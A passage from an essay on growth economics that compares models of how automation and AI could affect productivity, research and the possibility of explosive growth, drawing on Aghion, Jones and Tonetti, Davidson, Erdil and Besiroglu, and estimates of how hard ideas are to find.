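|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 16 | 1/2 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 16 | 2/3 | 7.2 | 20% |

In the second row, the economy has four times as many machines as in the first but uses them for the same tasks. Output is only 18 percent higher, and capital's share is lower because machine work is so much cheaper. In the third row, machines also take over a third of the tasks that people were still doing. Output nearly doubles, and capital's share returns to 20 percent.

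Automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, while the accumulation of machines lowers it by making each automated task cheaper. Adding machines also cannot raise output above a ceiling that depends on the share of tasks automated. The ceiling is 4 when half the tasks are automated, 9 when two-thirds are, and 100 when 90 percent are. It rises because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks.

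### Steady growth with almost complete automation

In their main simulation of this model, Aghion and colleagues start with no automation and let machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling on output then rises by 2 percent a year, because it depends on the square of 1/(1−m). Machines do half of all tasks after about 70 years, 90 percent after 230 and 99 percent after 460, yet growth settles at 2 percent a year.

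In the simulation, capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at around one-third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, even though the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

To see how capital's share could be about one-third, suppose people invest 21 percent of output, machines wear out at 5 percent a year, and output grows at 2 percent a year. The capital stock then settles at three times annual output (0.21 divided by the sum of 0.05 and 0.02). When m is close to 1 and A is 1, the formula makes capital's share equal to output divided by capital, or one-third.

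This result holds only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. In the example, if machines took over more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital's share would approach 100 percent and the economy would in effect run on machines alone. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that automation can be fast enough to overcome Baumol's effect in this way even when tasks are complements. In that model, machines improve as quickly at the next task to be automated as at the ones they already do.

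A more serious limitation is that A has to stay constant. This means machines take over new tasks but never get better at old ones, an assumption Aghion and colleagues call too extreme. In a second simulation, they let A grow by 2 percent a year and chose the pace of automation that kept capital's share constant. Growth then rose faster and faster for 150 years, much as in Zeira's model. In a third simulation, thirty years of automation alternated with thirty years without any, while A grew by 0.4 percent a year. This produced periods of slow growth and a high capital share, somewhat like the recent period in the United States.

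The model therefore shows that a century of automation can leave growth unchanged. But small changes in the assumed pace of automation change the result, so the model gives no strong reason to expect that outcome. The actual pace of automation has to be measured.

### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure it in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their model also has essential tasks, but people and machines each have a separate productivity at every task, and these productivities can change over time. A firm automates a task once machines can do it as cheaply as people.

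At the moment of the switch, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP). The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than a worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Google contributed little in its first year and a great deal later. Their equation is

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

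The baseline covers people getting better at individual tasks and anything else that raises productivity, such as better allocation of resources. It excludes gains from education because official statisticians remove them before calculating TFP.

National accounts don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this from the historical literature. In their published prompt for the car industry, they asked for 100 tasks, such as engine assembly, that were necessary in 1950 and still are, and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task was automated every ten years from 1957 to 2017. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in the whole private business sector rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

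Under Zeira's formula, this increase would raise growth from 2 to 7 percent a year and capital's share of income to 81 percent. Capital's actual share was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023.

With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks raises the measured productivity of labour by 1.43 percent, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year therefore adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth in labour's productivity. Actual growth was 2.3 percent a year, which leaves about −0.1 points for the baseline. Since TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

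Jones and Tonetti defend a baseline near zero with the example of inverting a matrix without a computer. They think a graduate today is probably not much better at this than a graduate in 1950. The calculation also assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They support this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

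They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. Machine work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87 percent of TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

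The corresponding loss in agriculture is 28 percent. In individual industries, with automation frozen in 1987, it is 20 percent for computers, 50 percent for retail and software, and 57 percent for motor vehicles. These figures are lower partly because the losses had less time to build up.

The headline number is sensitive to the assumptions, as their robustness checks for private business show:

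| Assumption | Machines' annual lead over people (points, at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | no figure given |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row matters most. If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the baseline accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and the calculation no longer shows that freezing automation would have greatly reduced growth.

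Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". They do not yet have error margins, but plan to get them by repeating the measurement many times. The prompt for the car industry contains a line about the fraction of farms that had automated a task, apparently left over from the prompt for agriculture. The paper's estimates have also changed between drafts. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives machines a lead of at least 5 points a year, compared with at least 3 across all sectors in the March version. Balsinde's summary of a February presentation, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution to growth at around half.

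One piece of the evidence does not depend on ChatGPT. By a standard calculation, the productivity of US capital fell by 1.0 percent a year after 1950, while the productivity of labour rose by 2.3 percent a year. Automation can have this effect even though machines did not get worse. If tasks are complements, it lowers the calculated productivity of capital and raises that of labour, because it spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labour on fewer. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than the 87 percent figure.

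If automation did contribute that much, electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have slowed. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) argued that ideas get harder to find, so an economy that had only the steam engine would soon have run into diminishing returns. In this account, each great technology replaced the fading contribution of the last.

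### The shrinking share of income that goes to computers

The case for weak links depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, being below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than individual tasks are.

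Computers provide a more direct test of whether σ is above 1. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computing has become far cheaper as a result. If σ were above 1, businesses would have increased their use of computing enough to raise computers' share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's data, computers' share of private business income rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Although computers spread throughout the economy, their price fell faster than their use increased.

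Some of the missing income may be recorded elsewhere in the statistics. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World*, report that the share of income going to software and related assets has been rising. They also note that when a company rents computing power from a cloud provider, national accounts often record the rental as a running cost of that company rather than a use of capital. The fall in the computer share is consistent with a σ below 1, but it does not establish whether σ is below 1 for software or AI.

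### Tools that made researchers more productive

Most of these machines helped make goods, but the loop also needs research. Some earlier inventions did speed up research. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but its effect on growth ended once everyone had one. The electric dynamo led to further innovations, because factories no longer had to arrange their machines around belts from a central engine. The microscope made other discoveries easier.

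Economists call inventions like the microscope "inventions of methods of invention". Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn this way in 1957. Hybridisation was a method that breeders could reuse to create new varieties, each suited to a different place. Baily and colleagues also list the printing press, the telescope, the DNA sequencer, the corporate laboratory and the computer.

Better research tools are expected to raise productivity growth for longer than an invention like the light bulb does. In the idea production function, a better research tool raises θ. When β is above 0, this raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, as a one-time increase in research staff would.

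Without a growing number of researchers, lasting growth would need one new research tool after another. In an article excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that many of the great technologies since 1870 automated parts of research, apparently without changing the long-run growth rate.

All of these tools still required people at some step. A printing press copies a treatise, but somebody has to write it. Breeders had to choose which plants to cross and judge the results in the field. A computer inverts a large matrix almost instantly, but Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

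Earlier technologies did not restart the loop between population and ideas because a richer society could buy more microscopes and computers but could not increase its number of scientists in the same way. If research tasks are complements, ten microscopes per biologist are not much better than two.

### Two readings of AI

On one reading, AI is the next technology in this series. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view that they call AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they argue that a more capable model changes the economy only after a long chain of events. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can happen only so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century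 technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

A breakthrough in AI capabilities would not be evidence against their position, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They expect the same of AI systems that improve themselves, because better technical design cannot remove an obstacle outside the system, such as a regulation or an organisation that won't change.

Electricity and computing both took decades to transform the economy, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on timing. But slow adoption explains a delay better than it explains a constant growth rate. A technology that could restore the feedback loop would still do so if companies took thirty years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to the foreseeable future and say they do not know what comes after it.

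The other reading is that AI could become the first technology to do every task in research, including choosing what to study. Past experience would then be a poor guide. When σ = 0.5 in the model of Aghion and colleagues, the ceiling on output is 100 if machines do 90 percent of tasks and 10,000 if they do 99 percent, but there is no ceiling if they do all of them. A century and a half of partial automation is good evidence that partial automation leaves growth roughly unchanged, but it is little evidence of what would happen if people had no essential tasks left.

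*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. Coey finds their model very reasonable as an account of past growth but doubts that parameters estimated from the past will hold for AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is the bottleneck. The model also has no digital workers that firms could add in large numbers. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Even in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations of the future, growth can explode once the last weak links are gone.

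Jones has moved towards the second reading. In his 2025 talk, he said his career might have been expected to make him a pessimist, but he found the case for a break with the past persuasive over 25 years, though not over five. In slides from May 2026, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Generative AI's resemblance to earlier technologies does not show which reading is right. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention. But they also put printing and computers in both categories, and computers did not raise long-run growth. AI can raise long-run growth only if it removes the human step that those inventions left in place.

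### Facts that would separate the two readings

The models above imply different patterns in several things that economists can observe, at least in principle.

| What to observe | AI as the next general-purpose technology | AI able to do every research task |
|---|---|---|
| Research teams that get more computing power but no more people | Gains level off | Gains continue |
| People's share of research spending as AI gets cheaper | Stays high or rises | Falls towards zero |
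| AI's share of national income as it gets cheaper | Rises during adoption, then falls | Keeps rising |
| Productivity growth | Rises for a decade or two, then falls back | Can keep rising |

The first two tests are the most direct because they concern research itself. If people remain necessary at some step, that step becomes the expensive part of research, just as assembly became the expensive part of building houses. Spending on human researchers would then remain substantial however good the machines became. A laboratory that spent almost all its budget on computing and still made discoveries at a rising rate would be evidence for the second reading.

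The income share is easier to find in official statistics but harder to interpret. Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking it alongside the rental price of AI. In their simplest model, if AI's price halves relative to wages, the ratio of AI's income to labour's income falls by 29 percent when σ is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent when σ is 1.5. But the share can also rise when σ is below 1, if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The share for computers rose in the late 1990s and then fell for two decades, so a few years of increase would be weak evidence that σ is above 1. A few companies also make most of the investment in advanced models, so their spending can dominate the national figures before other businesses have changed much. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates so far are consistent with weak links and with companies that have not yet reorganised to use AI well.

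Productivity growth is the most important outcome, but it will probably be the last to show whether AI has restarted the feedback loop. Syverson cautions that the data cannot yet show with certainty whether AI is affecting the whole economy. Even a clear acceleration would not settle the question at first, because earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing also produced one. The data would distinguish AI from them only if the growth rate kept rising after most businesses had adopted AI.

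## How AI could take the place of population in the loop

In rich countries, higher output no longer leads people to have more children, but it can pay for more computer chips. If a chip running the right software could do everything a researcher does, a richer society could again turn extra output into extra research.

### From more people to more machines

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, made this argument in a study for Open Philanthropy, the organisation that also published Roodman's work. He asks readers to imagine that Google announces robots able to do any job for less than a person would cost. Total labour would then consist of people plus robots, and the economy could build more robots whenever it had output to invest. He divides history into periods according to what higher output adds:

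| Period | What higher output adds | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who find more ideas | Rising |
| About 1880 to the present | Richer people, but not more of them | Roughly constant |
| If AI can replace workers | More AI systems, which find more ideas | Rising |

The first break comes earlier in Davidson's account than in Kremer's data, where world population growth rises until the 1960s. Davidson is describing the richest countries, where birth rates fell first.

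He also makes the argument in terms of capital. If an economy keeps producing laptops, people at first become more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. AI could replace both the laptop and its user, so further investment would keep raising output.

This prediction seems to require that AI be different from every earlier technology. Davidson partly accepts this, since he expects research on AI to pay off far more than the average research of the past century. But he is also predicting a return to the pattern of most of history, when output could add to the workforce and growth accelerated. He expects the same to happen if output can add to the workforce again.

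The prediction would be weaker if growth stopped accelerating for some other reason, such as ideas becoming much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this possibility with several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output, even with the diminishing returns to research that economists have observed. The fall in births would also have ended the acceleration if ideas had been much easier to find. He concludes that the fall in births was probably the main cause, though he is uncertain. The test relies on the same family of models as the prediction, so it is not independent evidence.

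Davidson defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, whether or not the rate keeps rising. He thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive this century, and more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth will follow if it does. Together these imply at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth, and his own estimate is about 30 percent. Experts in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100, but the survey had no questions about advanced AI or about outcomes they considered unlikely.

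### Kremer's condition with machines in place of people

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how strong the new loop would have to be. They are researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. In their model machines do all the work, so that

Y = A·K^a

K includes the AI systems, and a measures how strongly output rises with the amount of capital. If a is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. If production also needs land, minerals or other inputs in fixed supply, a is below 1. Growth accelerates if

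λ/β + a > 1

To see why, suppose the number of machines doubles and research keeps the same share of them, so research effort also doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/β at about 0.32 for the US economy, which implies that the stock of ideas eventually rises by about 25 percent. Output more than doubles if the extra machines alone raise it by more than 60 percent, which requires a to be above 0.68. The economy can then afford to more than double its machines.

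This is the same condition as in Kremer's farming economy, where λ/β had to be greater than land's share of output. Erdil and Besiroglu require λ/β to be greater than 1 − a, the combined share of the inputs that output cannot buy. With β around 3 and a land share of one-third, the farming economy was on the borderline, but an economy run by machines would be well above it if fixed inputs accounted for, say, a tenth of output.

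Their second argument does not need new ideas at all. The stock of ideas stays fixed, but output can pay for both ordinary capital and AI workers. If the economy invests a share s of its output, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year when an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 prices for hardware that could match a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed, 10^15 operations per second. At this cost, an investment share of 20 percent would be enough. Growth in this version is very fast but settles at a constant rate because, without new ideas, doubling the inputs only doubles output.

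The calculation depends heavily on the cost estimate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assume, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The price of computing halves roughly every 2.5 years, according to an estimate they cite, so falling prices would offset a tenfold difference in about eight years. But they also assume that AI software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and they leave out the cost of robots. A spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. By their estimate, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

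Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds that, by the end of the century, automation will become widespread and growth will then exceed 30 percent a year.

### The trouble with projecting from such models

A sceptic can reply that these models come close to assuming their conclusion. They assume that machines can do all the work and that output can buy more machines, and rapid growth follows from a few lines of algebra. The models leave out whether firms, governments and consumers could keep up with an economy that doubles every two or three years. The value of 0.32 comes from an economy in which people did the research and productivity grew by a percent or two a year, and nobody knows whether it would still hold at 30 percent a year.

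Erdil and Besiroglu accept much of this. They warn against being confident in the forecast because it extends economic models beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. Davidson acknowledges that attempts to choose between growth theories using data often give conflicting results.

A related complaint is that the outcome changes abruptly when returns to investment cross a threshold. In the condition above, growth accelerates if λ/β + a is slightly more than 1 and fades if it is slightly less. This sensitivity matters if the true sum is near 1, but with a close to 1 and λ/β at 0.32, it exceeds 1 by a fair margin. Steady growth is even more sensitive, because it requires the sum to be exactly 1 unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, keeps the economy growing. A forecast of 2 percent growth for another century therefore also depends on a model, even if the model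 is unstated.

The models are most useful for working out what would follow if machines could replace people, but they provide little evidence about whether or when machines will be able to.

### What happens as machines take over research

The models so far automate the whole economy at once. Aghion and colleagues also modeled the automation of research separately. In most of their examples, people still make all the goods, so Y = A·L, but machines do some or all of the research tasks. The result depends on how much of the research machines take over and whether automation continues.

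Suppose first that machines take over half of all research tasks and automation then stops. With σ = 0.5 and plenty of computing power, researchers can concentrate on the other half, which makes them four times as productive. If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, the stock of ideas ends up 56 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to λn/β, so this is another level effect. Growth would stay higher permanently only in Romer's case, where β is 0.

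If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the researchers are concentrated on fewer and fewer tasks. Each year has the same effect as an increase in their number. The growth rate of ideas becomes

g = (c + n) / β

where n is again the growth in the number of researchers and c is the extra growth in effective research from automation. With σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year makes c equal to 2 percent. If the number of researchers also grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 0.97 percent a year instead of 0.32. If the number of researchers is constant, ideas still grow by 0.65 percent a year, whereas without automation their growth would fade to zero.

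In this case, AI makes up for missing population growth without causing an explosion. To keep ideas growing at 1 percent a year with a constant number of researchers, machines would have to take over about 1.6 percent of the remaining research tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, across all tasks in US private business, machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. A similar pace in research could therefore keep ideas growing at roughly their recent rate, as long as there was enough computing power and there were always more tasks to automate.

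Full automation of research changes the equation itself. Machines replace researchers as the research input, so

growth rate of A = K / A^β

apart from a constant. People still make the goods, so output rises in proportion to A, and investment eventually raises K along with it. If K simply keeps pace with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises over time only if β is below 1. For example, if β is 0.5 and ideas start out growing at 2 percent a year, the growth rate reaches 4 percent after 50 years and 20 percent after 90, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite after 100.

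Growth does not explode at β = 3.1, even though machines do all the research. A 1 percent gain in ideas raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines. But the economy needs 3.1 percent more research to make the next 1 percent gain as quickly as the last. With population growth of 1 percent, ideas eventually grow 0.48 percent a year, only slightly faster than the 0.32 percent without machines.

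Aghion and colleagues also found that an explosion does not require machines to do everything. In this example machines do part of the work in both research and goods production, and σ is 1 in both. In the notation used here, growth explodes if

machines' share of research > β × people's share of goods production

If machines do half of each, the condition holds whenever β is below 1. With σ below 1, any essential task that only people can do prevents the explosion.

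The last step in the paper's proof of this result was wrong, but the result still holds. Phil Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and Jones also links to one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The copy of the paper on Jones's website has this and other corrections, mostly of misprints, in the margins.

### How much automation would be enough

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), studied this condition in more detail. In the version with a single research sector, growth is explosive if

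β(1−α)(1−f_Y) < γ + f_A(1−γ)

Here α is the share of goods production that depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. The remaining 1 − α is work that people do now, and AI takes over a fraction f_Y of it. In research, γ is the share that depends on laboratory equipment, and AI takes over a fraction f_A of the rest. The left side is therefore β times people's share of goods production, and the right side is machines' share of research.

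The condition comes from following a 1 percent gain in ideas around the loop, with λ = 1. If people's share of goods production is 0.6, the gain raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67 percent, once investment has caught up. The economy can then buy 1.67 percent more machines for research. If machines do a tenth of the research, total research effort rises by 0.167 percent. Dividing this by β = 3.1 gives a further gain in ideas of 0.05 percent. Growth is explosive if the further gain is larger than the original 1 percent.

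The table uses β = 3.1, 1 − α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1. The last column shows the rate at which income per person would eventually grow if population grew by 1 percent a year.

| Research tasks automated | Goods tasks automated | Gain returned by a 1% gain in ideas | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.57% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.30% | 0.76% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.54% | 1.2% |
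| 100% | 40% | 0.90% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.08% | Explosive |
| 65% | 65% | 1.05% | Explosive |

Without AI, the loop returns only about a twentieth of what it would need to sustain itself, so today's economy is far from explosive growth. Automating all research would raise this to about half. That isn't enough, because research can expand only as fast as the economy that pays for it, and that economy would still depend on a limited number of workers. For growth to become explosive, AI would also have to take over about 46 percent of the work people do to produce goods and services.

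Below the threshold, automation strengthens the effect of population growth but cannot replace it. Every growth rate in the last column is proportional to population growth, including the 8.6 percent. If the population stopped growing, the long-run rate would be zero in every row except the explosive ones. Above the threshold, growth accelerates even with a constant population.

When σ = 1, these percentages measure shares of spending rather than numbers of tasks, so a hundred cheap automated tasks may count for less than one expensive task that people still do.

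### Adding software and hardware

The single-sector version treats an AI worker as an ordinary machine, although research on AI can improve the worker itself. Aghion and colleagues include a simple example in which an AI system works on its own intelligence. If β for this research is negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. If production requires physical tasks, smarter software alone has only a limited effect on output. Output also becomes infinite at a finite date if the AI can find ways to improve the physical tasks without limit.

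Davidson and colleagues include such effects by modelling research as a network in which progress in one field speeds up work in others. They distinguish two kinds of feedback. In a technological feedback loop, ideas in one field directly speed up research in the same field or another, as when better AI software helps write the next version. In an economic feedback loop, ideas raise output, and the higher output pays for more research.

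Consider three fields: software, hardware and all other research. The amount of AI labour depends on the number of chips, the quality of the chips and the quality of the software running on them. Leaving out laboratory equipment for simplicity, growth is explosive if

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(β_A(1−α)) + f_Y > 1

The letters S, H and A stand for software, hardware and other research, and each f is the fraction of people's work that AI has taken over.

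Each term measures how much additional AI labour results from a 1 percent increase in AI labour. If AI does half of all software research, 1 percent more AI labour raises software research effort by 0.5 percent. With β_S = 1, software eventually improves by 0.5 percent, which makes every chip more productive and so adds 0.5 percent to AI labour. The hardware term works the same way. The last two terms cover AI's contributions to other research and to making goods, which raise economic output and so help pay for more chips.

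The thresholds below assume a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research, with the same level of automation in each field listed. The last column repeats the calculation with a β of 0.4 for hardware.

| Where AI does part of the work | Share needed for an explosion | If β for hardware is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% | 40% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 29% |
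| All research and goods production | 13% | 20% |

These shares are far lower than in the single-sector version, mainly because of hardware. A β of 0.2 means that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes chips 5 percent better. Automating hardware research therefore counts for five times as much as automating the same share of software research, and about nine times as much as automating other research.

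The low threshold for hardware is also a reason for caution, because engineers have used computers to design chips for decades and growth has not exploded. Computers may account for less than a fifth of the cost of chip design. If they don't, either β for hardware must be higher than 0.2 or σ must be below 1.

For the economy as a whole, income from AI would have to equal about 13 percent of what workers now earn, or 8 percent of all income if labour's share is 60 percent. By comparison, computers of all kinds account for only 3 percent of private business income in Jones and Tonetti's data.

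In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors. The simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years. With the values above, software contributes 1 to the sum, hardware 0.25 and the rest 0.08, for a total of 1.33. Fully automated software research alone would be exactly at the threshold of 1, so even small contributions from other sectors push the total past it. But the margin depends on β for software. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion.

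The six-year result depends on the simulation's assumption that AI can do all software research, and on σ being close enough to 1 or automation being fast enough to overcome bottlenecks. It also depends on the starting trends, because the condition above determines whether growth explodes but not how long it takes. The result is therefore not a forecast of when growth will explode.

Anton Korinek, one of the paper's four economists, has since mentioned a shorter period, telling Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". Korinek now heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which develops AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. He also told Cole that AI was not yet visible in economy-wide statistics.

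### A model in which the surge is temporary

By contrast, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* that a growth explosion is not imminent. In their simulations, based on US data, AI can cause a burst of new ideas, after which growth again follows population.

In one of their three models, general knowledge and AI knowledge each help researchers in the other field. They set λ to 0.8 in both fields and β to 3.1 for general knowledge and 0.4 for AI. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, general knowledge eventually grows by 1.6 percent a year and AI knowledge by 5.2 percent. Without AI, general knowledge would grow by only 0.26 percent a year. But even with AI, growth in both fields is still proportional to growth in the number of researchers.

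They then started the model from estimates of today's stocks of knowledge and used official projections of US population growth. Growth in AI knowledge surged for around 10 years and then declined. Growth in general knowledge also sped up for a while, but by less.

The model has a technological feedback loop but no economic one. AI is a stock of knowledge that helps human researchers, and there is no capital, so higher output cannot buy additional AI researchers. The simulations therefore show what happens if AI remains a research tool, but do not test whether output could buy a replacement for researchers. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that AI able to replace all human labour would make that possible, but in January 2024 they regarded such AI as science fiction. They suggest adding physical capital to the model in future work.

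Even without the economic loop, their conclusion is sensitive to β. The two fields reinforce each other strongly enough for an explosion if λ² is greater than the product of the two βs. With their values, λ² is 0.64 and the product is 1.24. If β for AI were 0.2, the value used for hardware in the previous calculation, the product would be 0.62 and growth would explode.

One of their results for a shrinking population also cannot be right. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, they report long-run growth of −1.6 percent for general knowledge and −5.2 percent for AI. But knowledge never decreases in their equations, so its growth rate can fall toward zero but not below it. Knowledge would stagnate in the long run, as in Jones's "empty planet".

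### How the new loop would differ from the old one

If AI can replace researchers, the new loop could run much faster than the old one. A child born today will not do research for at least twenty years, and world population growth has never been much above 2 percent a year, which doubles the population in 35 years. An AI researcher can start work as soon as someone installs a chip and copies the software onto it. If the number of AI workers grew by 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three years.

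Raising a child also becomes more expensive as wages rise, while computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing continues to halve every 2.5 years, the same budget will buy sixteen times as much computing power after ten years, even if the software does not improve.

Romer's example of a rival skill was the ability to add, which nobody can copy from one person to another. But once a computer has learned a skill, the skill is a file that any number of machines can use, though the machines themselves remain rival. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that developers can spread the cost of training a system over a vast number of copies. Developers can also copy only the best system, whereas a human workforce always includes people of very different abilities.

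Improvements also spread faster among AI systems than among people. A better way of teaching mathematics mostly helps people who are still at school, and each of them has to learn it separately. Better software can raise the productivity of every existing chip within days. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates suggesting that, in image recognition, software progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every 9 to 16 months. Past population growth had no equivalent, since a new idea did not instantly make every living inventor more capable.

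The old loop also had advantages. Human researchers can run physical experiments themselves, whereas AI researchers need robots or human assistants. People also had children for reasons unrelated to research, so the number of potential inventors grew without anyone having to invest in it, but the number of AI researchers grows only if companies or governments keep buying chips.

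## Whether ideas also get harder to find for machines

How much growth AI researchers could produce depends heavily on β, which measures how strongly ideas get harder to find. Every estimate of β so far comes mainly from research done by people. Those estimates will hold for machines only if the reasons research has become harder also apply to machines.

### How economists measure research productivity

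Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by research effort. With λ = 1, the idea production function gives

research productivity = θ / A^β

When β is positive, research productivity falls as A rises, and economists can estimate β from how fast it falls.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues made such estimates for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, since a laboratory whose budget doubles only because salaries doubled has no more researchers than before. For the whole economy, they measured research output by TFP growth and research spending by investment in intellectual property, such as research and software.

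Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of roughly 35 percent a year held steady from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. If we count research effort in 1971 as one unit, each unit raised chip density by 35 percent a year in 1971 but by only 2 percent a year (35/18) in 2014. Growth stays steady when λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of A. Research effort grew about 7 percent a year (18-fold over 43 years), so with λ = 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2.

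For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1. That figure could be too high if the average graduate has become less talented as more people go to college. Wages for a graduate of constant ability would then have risen faster than the figures show, and research effort would have grown more slowly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix* to the paper, therefore repeated the calculations with wages that grow an extra 1 percent a year:

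| Field | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| TFP of chip makers | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 |
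| Cotton yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though β is much lower for chips. This is because β measures the added difficulty per doubling of A, and chip density doubled more than 20 times. After each doubling, chip makers needed only about 15 percent more researchers to keep up the pace. For the whole economy, where β = 3.1, maintaining the same growth rate after the stock of ideas doubles requires 8.6 times as much research.

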